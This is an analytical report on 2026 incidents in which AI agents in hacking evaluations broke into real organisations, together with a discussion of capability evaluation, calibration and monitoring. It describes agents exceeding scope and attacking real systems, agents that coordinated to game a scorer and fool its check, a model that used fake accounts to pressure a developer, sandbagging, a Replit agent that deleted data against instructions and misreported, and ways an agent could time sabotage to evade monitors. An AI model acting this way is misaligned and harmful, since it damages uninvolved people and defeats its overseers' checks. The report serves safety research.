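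Reminders helped Mythos 5 only briefly. When the last message it read said that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When that message came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. The model had been told the scope in both cases, so missing information can't explain the difference. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity gave it a kind of momentum.

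Mythos 5's stated belief that nothing was real also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that checks transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included its written reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions.

### The model that stopped

In July, the third incident looked the most reassuring. It involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, whose intended target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning and tests to work out whether that internet was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then broke into a company's systems, believing they were part of another competitor's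 exercise. Eventually it recognised the company's name, declared its systems out of scope, and stopped.

Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, since the newest of the three had stopped unprompted. The replays made this less likely. Anthropic reported in September that the model stopped within ten actions of the company's name appearing in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But a model that had explained the company away once might keep doing so and could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

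A firm belief about the situation did control this model's actions. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the inserted sentence said that the environment was simulated. This is the clearest evidence from the three incidents that a true belief could have prevented the harm.

The difficulty was getting the model to form that belief from the evidence. Separate copies judged that 66% of what it saw during its tests pointed to the real internet, but the model itself had read only 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed the whole test period, the model decided it was in a simulation 75% of the time. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted the bias whenever Anthropic asked about it, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded the environment was real.

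### Knowing that a task is impossible

Accurate self-assessment did not prevent the fourth incident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It understood that it could no longer complete the exercise and tried to end it, but the command failed because of another error in the set-up. According to Anthropic, the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Unable to stop, it explored further and broke into a machine that it assumed was part of the exercise but that belonged to an unrelated party. There it collected credentials and read one person's private information.

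A working way to end the task might have done more good than better self-knowledge. Anthropic tested this on the internal research model by telling it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. But from the point where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

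An agent that recognises an impossible task is safer only if it is willing and able to stop, and training can also affect whether it accepts failure. Anthropic had built some training tasks that a model could not legitimately complete, and rewarded the model only for accepting this. It left these tasks out of the version it released as Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst.

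### The attack on Hugging Face

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had also judged correctly that they could not do their tasks. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the specified way. One agent with an impossible task found a place to post messages that other agents could see, and it asked for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this place as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

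The agents misjudged how they would be scored. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without exploiting the program. They concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check, and broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how it worked.

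AI agents working for METR studied the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not check these labels carefully. It also says that the agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help.

A true belief about the scoring would probably have prevented the attack, because the agents would have cheated successfully and had less reason to go to Hugging Face. This is not reassuring, since they were already willing to cheat and a different obstacle might have led them somewhere else.

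Better situational awareness would have done little, because the agents already knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. Unlike Mythos 5, they did not think they were in a simulation, yet they rarely held back from attacking the company. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that decided not to take part and a few that limited what they did. It found that between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

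### What the agents achieved together

An agent that knew its task was hopeless was more useful to the group. Suppose an agent has a chance p of completing its task and places a value V on doing so. If it runs an experiment that is certain to ruin the task, it expects to lose p × V, which is almost nothing when p is close to zero. Agents on the message board looked for others in this position and persuaded them to run experiments that could end their own runs. One still had a large budget and hesitated, but agreed after reasoning, "own utility maybe already near zero." An overconfident agent would have thought it had more to lose and might have refused.

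Experiments like these helped the group reach milestones that, according to METR, its members could not have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scoring. Some agents arranged that, after they had finished, information about the scoring would reach the others. One such attempt revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

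The group was also less vulnerable to overconfidence than a single agent would have been. The agents' environments occasionally reset, and one agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, based on very little evidence. It was wrong, and the others soon said so. Another agent tried to force a reset and never reported back. The rest concluded that it had destroyed its own run and warned each other not to repeat the experiment. That error would have ended a lone agent's project, but the group lost one agent out of hundreds.

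At least one agent weighed its chances sensibly, though its estimates may have been wrong. It was close to submitting its answer and more than 90% confident that its flag would pass. It considered adding another way of cheating but decided against it, because it estimated that the addition would help in less than 5% of cases and put its task at risk in perhaps more than 20%.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face rested on a mistake and gained them little by their own standard. Those that looked for a connection between the company's systems and their own tasks found none, and METR found no case in which the attack helped them deceive the scorer. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. By then, the group had broken into the company's systems and obtained private database records and code.

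### Suspecting a test

Mythos 5 also acted against real people in a capture-the-flag test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which AISI reported on in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (about 21%) and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

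That rate is far higher than six in 141,006. The second rate covers different models and many kinds of exercise, so it is weak evidence of what Mythos 5 will do when it has internet access and meets an obstacle.

Anthropic tried to reproduce such behaviour in simulated exercises whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that in all the harmful runs, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. Because the exercises were in fact simulated, the results may overstate what the models would do to a target they could less easily dismiss as fake.

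Newer models may behave better because they have better judgement, or because they suspect they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a later Anthropic test called Siren, which did not settle the question. Siren gave models routine maintenance work in a closed environment with a deliberate gap, and left login details or files outside it that could help them finish. Four recent models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. But the recent models also mentioned that they might be in a test more often, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models.

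A model that suspects a test may behave worse in a hacking exercise, because it concludes that nothing is real and its actions don't matter, but better during maintenance, because it concludes that somebody is watching. If the newer models were cautious because they thought they were being watched, a model that correctly recognised an ordinary job would be more dangerous than one that wrongly suspected a test.

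Knowing the rules seems to help more reliably. The models left the environment 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described its limits and told them to stop if they needed access they had not been given. Mythos 5 still left it in almost a quarter of scenarios, which is consistent with its failure to heed reminders in the earlier replays.

### Two earlier incidents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The attackers told Claude that it worked for a security company and was doing defensive testing. Claude also overstated its results to them, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting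 public information as an important discovery.

These two errors had opposite effects. The attackers relied on Claude's false belief about the work, and Claude might have refused if it had known the truth. Its overstated results slowed the attackers down because they had to check its claims. Better situational awareness could therefore have reduced the harm, while better self-assessment would probably have made the campaign more effective.

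In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database although its user, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no changes. Lemkin said the agent then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. The agent had understated what was possible, which is the reverse of overconfidence. A true belief about recovery would not have prevented the deletion, but if Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim, he might have lost recoverable data.

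### Comparing the incidents

Nobody can tell from these incidents how often a false belief leads to harm. People investigate when something has gone wrong, so an agent that misjudges its situation and does no damage usually leaves no public record. The incidents also differ in their models, tasks and instructions. Anthropic's replays come closest to a controlled comparison, but many begin from a transcript in which the model has already gone off course, and they cover only a few runs.

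The evidence from these incidents also concerns situational awareness more than self-assessment. No investigators routinely asked agents how likely they were to succeed and compared the answers with the results, as researchers did in the experiments on software tasks. Most of what is known about the agents' beliefs comes from their written reasoning and their answers to later questions, neither of which fully reveals why a model acts.

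None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They show that agents can break into companies while badly mistaken about their situation, but not whether agents with the same mistakes could do much more damage to better-defended targets. In the table, "unclear" means the evidence above does not settle the point.

| Incident | Self-assessment | Situational awareness | Planning | Would a true belief have prevented the harm? |
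|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | Unclear | Knew that the company was real, but thought it had permission | Long search for a goal that others had set | Mostly, if the belief was about permission |
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Unclear | Called the internet simulated despite strong evidence | Chose its own method and kept to it for over 1,300 actions | Probably, but only if the model was certain |
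| Internal research model breaks into a company | Knew that it had lost its original target | Took the internet for a replica, then recognised a real company | Long search for a new target | Yes, if it was firm |
| Early Opus 4.6 breaks into an unrelated machine | Knew that it could not finish | Took the machine for part of the exercise | Improvised after it failed to end the task | Possibly, but a working exit might have been enough |
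| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Unclear | Unclear | Used fake accounts to put pressure on a developer | Unclear |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Many knew that their tasks were impossible | Knew that the attack was out of scope, but were wrong about the scoring | Divided work among hundreds of agents over several days | Probably, because they could have cheated without it |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Overstated its results | Had a false account of whom it was working for | People chose the targets and approved the main steps | Possibly, if it had known the purpose of the work |
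| Replit agent deletes a database | Wrongly said that the user could not restore the data | Had instructions to make no changes | Hardly any needed | No, if the belief was about recovery |

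## What follows for risk assessment and capability evaluation

A capability evaluation records what a model does when given a task. This is better evidence than the model's own account of its abilities, though asking for that account would take much less work. Most models greatly overstate their abilities, and a model with something to hide might understate them. If a model breaks into a test server, it is able to break into that server, whatever it believed beforehand.

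A model's failure at a task is harder to interpret than its success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have had a vague prompt, the wrong tools or bad luck, or it may not have tried.

### What a failed test shows

A failed test is good evidence of inability only if the test would probably have brought the ability out. Let π be the chance, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that a model with the ability would show it in the test. Then:

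P(has the ability | failed) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

Suppose π is 50%. If strong elicitation raises s to 90%, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. If s is only 30%, a failure lowers it only to about 41%, so the evaluator learns little.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes how its evaluators try to raise s. They use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, and test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, they may also train it further, as an attacker could. OpenAI still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a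 model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. Google therefore wants its evaluations to be cautious, with alert thresholds that trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A hundred straight failures lower that limit to about 3%. If the true rate is 1%, ten attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

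None of this helps if the model is sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's policy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

### Why a model's ignorance does not protect people for long

A model that underrates itself may leave a dangerous ability unused. It might be able to break into a hospital's records system but never try, because it thinks such systems are too secure. This protects the hospital only until a user orders the model to try. That user needs no special skill to discover the ability, and can tell others about it.

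A new tool can have the same effect. The model may have correctly judged that it could not get into the system with only a command line, but that judgment can become wrong once its developer gives it a program for finding software flaws. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when the conditions of use change significantly, for example when the company lets users train a model further or adds major features.

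The model may also succeed by chance. Suppose it attempts a task in one run out of 1,000 and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If the successful run can save a note or post a message, other copies no longer have to discover the ability themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries in this way.

### How the frameworks word their thresholds

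OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published levels of ability at which they think a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these levels describe what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, covers a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The definition does not depend on whether the model knows it can do these things. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra had become the company's first model at this level, because of what it could do "with the right tools and access".

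Self-assessment may still affect whether a model reaches the threshold. An agent given only a general goal has to choose a strategy, and it will do badly if it keeps choosing strategies it can't carry out. The test therefore measures self-assessment indirectly, combined with everything else that makes an attack succeed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a level for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as those AI companies use to build their next models. It covers systems that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". A model that has never considered sabotage, or wrongly expects to fail at it, would still count. But the definition also requires some capacity for subterfuge, and an agent that acts in secret benefits from knowing what it can do without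 being caught.

Google defines its critical levels as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. It is also the only one of the three companies to name a kind of self-knowledge in a threshold, a lower level called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". That threshold does not name self-assessment.

Poor self-assessment could matter later, when a company has to argue that a model near or above a threshold is safe. One claim OpenAI lists for such an argument is that the model can't act autonomously. Anthropic writes that the argument about sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", as long as the risk is merely plausible. A model's inability to judge its own chances of success could reasonably count as such a limitation. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. An agent that can't tell which sabotage people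 will notice is worse at avoiding detection.

### "This model is safe because it cannot judge its chances"

A developer might argue that its model has the skill to slip harmful code past monitors but can't tell which attempts will work, so the monitors would catch it before it did much damage. Barkan and colleagues support a cautious version of this argument. They think poor self-assessment limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models.

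The argument works when a failed attempt is visible, people respond to it quickly, and the agent has no way to rehearse. These conditions can hold for evading oversight and for attempts at takeover, but not for attacks on systems that nobody watches closely or for an agent that works for a skilled criminal. The argument also gives no reassurance about accidents.

Even where the conditions hold, an agent can have a dangerous amount of self-knowledge despite a poor average score. For example, an agent might write 1,000 pieces of code, including 50 in which it could hide a flaw that the monitor would miss. If it picked one piece at random, it would have a 5% chance of success. But it might sometimes have a hunch that it could succeed, say for 20% of the 50 real opportunities and 1% of the other 950 pieces.

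| | Pieces of code | Agent has a hunch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor would miss the flaw | 50 | 10 |
| Monitor would catch the flaw | 950 | 9.5 |

If the agent waits for a hunch, its chance of success rises to 10/19.5, or about 51%. Yet its AUROC is only about 0.60, which sounds little better than chance. Two of the models tested by Kaddour and colleagues scored slightly higher on software repairs before starting work. Those models may not have had such hunches, but their AUROC does not rule it out. A developer who relies on an agent's poor self-assessment would also have to show how often the agent is right when it is most confident.

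The argument is unlikely to hold for long. Barkan and colleagues mention a study by Fang and colleagues that tried to improve calibration by adding a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt, which requires no training. A developer that gives its agents a memory might do something similar without realizing that this could change the agents' self-knowledge. The argument would also fail if the agent could consult another model trained on its track record, or practise on a copy of the monitor.

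Developers would therefore have to check the argument again for each new model and whenever they changed an agent's memory, tools or contact with other agents. They may not get much notice. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026, that evaluations from the previous few days had led it to conclude overnight that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Less than four weeks later, it decided that Astra had them. Those assessments were of ability, but an assessment of self-knowledge could become outdated just as fast.

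### The calibration dilemma

Developers also have good reasons to remove this limit. An agent that can warn its user that it will probably fail saves time and money, and might prevent the loss of a database. Barkan and colleagues describe research that trains models to decline to answer when uncertain, so that they make fewer things up. In October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version calls for models to be transparent about what they know and do not know. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not fully meet the updated guidelines and said it was exploring new training methods.

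The same training would help a hostile agent choose its moment. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 accidents a year at a cost of $1 million each, and better calibration would prevent half of them, saving $50 million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is hostile and will make one attempt at sabotage that would cost $10 billion. If better self-assessment raises the chance that this attempt succeeds from 5% to 51%, as in the example above, the expected loss grows by

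0.01 × 0.46 × $10 billion = $46 million

The benefit and the cost almost cancel out. If the chance that the model is hostile is 0.1%, the extra expected loss is only $4.6 million and the training is clearly worthwhile, but at 10% the loss is $460 million. These figures are invented, but they show that whether the training is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance of hostility, which nobody knows how to measure well.

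A company could try to get the benefit without the added risk by training for calibration only on ordinary work. But the improvement might spread to other work, since Yang and colleagues found that better self-assessment carried over to problems outside the training data. The company could instead leave the agent unchanged and give users estimates of its chance of success from a separate model trained on the agent's record. If the agent could not see these estimates, they would help users decide whether to assign a task without improving the agent's own judgment of its abilities. They would be less useful during a task, when the agent itself has to decide whether to stop and ask for help.

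Deliberately keeping a model badly calibrated seems a poor safeguard. It would make the agent worse for every honest user to hinder a rare dishonest agent, and a simple change to the prompt might undo it. It is more important that developers notice if training improves the model's calibration while their safety argument still depends on that calibration being poor.

### Measuring self-assessment separately

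Existing evaluations of dangerous abilities could also measure self-assessment if evaluators asked the model, in a separate conversation before each attempt, how likely it was to succeed. This would add little work because they already run the attempts. Barkan and colleagues suggest doing this with AI control evaluations, in which a model tries to write code whose harmful behaviour monitors will miss. Combining the results with a mathematical threat model could give a numerical estimate of the risk that people lose control of an AI.

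The benefit is clearest when two models have the same ability. If each can get harmful code past a monitor in 5% of cases, they get the same score on a capability evaluation. But if one cannot predict which cases those are and the other has the hunches described above, the second is about ten times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, so its developer would need better monitoring.

Evaluators would need to run the test without feedback to measure how well an agent would judge its first opportunity, and with feedback to measure how many failures it needs before its judgment improves. The second result would show how long people could rely on the agent's poor self-knowledge as a limit after it starts work. Barkan and colleagues propose repeating their contracts experiment with multi-step tasks, which would let them include models that reason at length. Evaluators would also have to keep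 the results out of later training data, or models might learn from them the self-knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

A useful test would have to be large. A standard approximation gives the uncertainty in an AUROC of 0.60:

| Tasks | Successes | 95% confidence interval for the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

With 100 tasks, evaluators could not tell whether the model was better than chance. Few sets of dangerous tasks are large enough to give a much clearer result, and measuring how often a model's rare predictions are correct would take even more tasks.

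A hostile model could also misreport its estimates. To check them, evaluators could offer it contracts with a penalty for failure and compare its choices with its stated chances of success. Choices and stated chances agreed closely in the contracts experiment, but those models had no obvious reason to conceal anything. A model feigning ignorance could make bad choices as well as give bad estimates. An estimate that researchers inferred from its activations would be harder to fake.

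### When the evaluation does the harm

Strong elicitation makes an evaluation more informative, but also more dangerous if the model can reach systems outside the test. In the tests where Claude models broke into three real organisations, Anthropic had left out the filters and monitoring it applies to released models, because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. Leaving out these safeguards was safe only as long as the test environment was closed, and Anthropic believes they would have blocked the attacks.

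Neither the testers nor, at first, the models knew that the models could reach the internet. People run this kind of test because they don't yet know what a model can do. If they are also wrong about what it can reach, they can't reliably judge how dangerous the test is.

The mistake lasted for months. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In one of the runs Anthropic found, the internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets while looking for an alternative to the target it had lost.

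Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. Evaluators could check every route to the internet before a test begins and watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But in its later replays, Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of the scope after a few more steps, which gives less reason to trust instructions alone.

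According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had stopped allowing live internet access during the training of its most advanced models by November 2026. Teams of its strongest models now continually try to escape the closed environment or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests the environment in the way evaluators test a model's capabilities, so OpenAI no longer has to rely on assurances that the environment is closed. As with any capability test, though, if these models fail, a better-equipped model might still succeed.

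Testing a model without internet access is safer, but it can underestimate the model's abilities, because the model may fail at an attack that it could carry out with access. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how much risk is justified to make tests more realistic.

### Whether early failures will warn people

If evaluations miss a dangerous agent, its first failure might still alert people before a more dangerous agent appears. The blogger titotal made this case with the "Leeroy Jenkins principle", named after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. In one of titotal's simulations, 1,000 hostile AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare for an attack. They need ten years, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, usually after about four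 years, before it is ready.

The principle works less well when there are few AIs. With ten, the first attack typically comes after about seven and a half years, and with three, there is a fair chance that the first attacker is ready. titotal also found that a well-prepared AI could strike first if abilities improved quickly and the early AIs' errors were small. Still, titotal considered an early failure much more likely and expected people to respond to a series of such failures with drastic restrictions on AI.

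Paul Christiano, who compared misaligned AIs to bad employees, was less sure that such failures would make people safe, because fixing them might leave only the patient AIs. The earlier failures would then count as a warning only if people were willing to generalise far enough from them.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will probably draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster small enough to survive. They think a fairly weak AI would cause such a disaster, so people could blame something other than the race to build superintelligence. After a terrorist attack that used AI, for example, companies could blame the terrorist and ask for permission to build a better AI for defence against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, companies could say that the AI was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would solve the problem.

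Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19. They think even the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, but such research continued with few restrictions. They allow that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one. As a precedent, they cite the September 11 attacks. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but the United States invaded it afterward because some officials had already wanted to overthrow its government.

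The incidents of 2026 were much smaller than the disasters these writers had in mind, but they are the best test of their views so far. They served as a warning, though not for the reason titotal gave, because the agents had mostly misjudged their situation rather than their abilities. Some of the failures also went unnoticed at first. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, which gives some support to titotal's view that early failures make people look harder.

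In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment: the attack and the evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. By November, OpenAI had also paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

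But OpenAI largely decided for itself what to pause and for how long. Its *Safety* page lists documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in late October and an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber in early November. The page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, although OpenAI was already rewriting it in August. The American government's main response also relied on voluntary action by companies. In September, the Associated Press reported that leading AI companies had signed a White House accord to police themselves through internal controls and an outside auditor. These responses fall far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

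Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that the company would blame the circumstances and hope that better models would behave better. This partly came true. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the models. It also took some comfort from its newest model having stopped by itself. But in September, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models.

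Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when an AI misbehaves, companies retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without ever finding the cause. They contrast this with NASA, whose engineers traced the fatal Apollo 1 fire to a probable wiring fault and redesigned the spacecraft. Anthropic's replays are a step toward that kind of investigation because they show which information changes a model's behaviour. They do not yet show what inside the model causes it to explain away the evidence.

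Christiano's prediction will take longer to test, and the new safeguards make it more relevant. OpenAI notes that its monitors work better on a model that writes down its intention to cheat than on one that doesn't. Suppose that 90 of every 100 dangerous incidents are visible and ten are hidden, and that developers eliminate 95% of the visible ones but only 10% of the hidden ones. That leaves 4.5 visible incidents and nine hidden ones. The total has fallen by about 86%, but two-thirds of the remaining incidents are hidden, compared with a tenth before. Someone who counted only the visible incidents would think that the danger had fallen by 95%.
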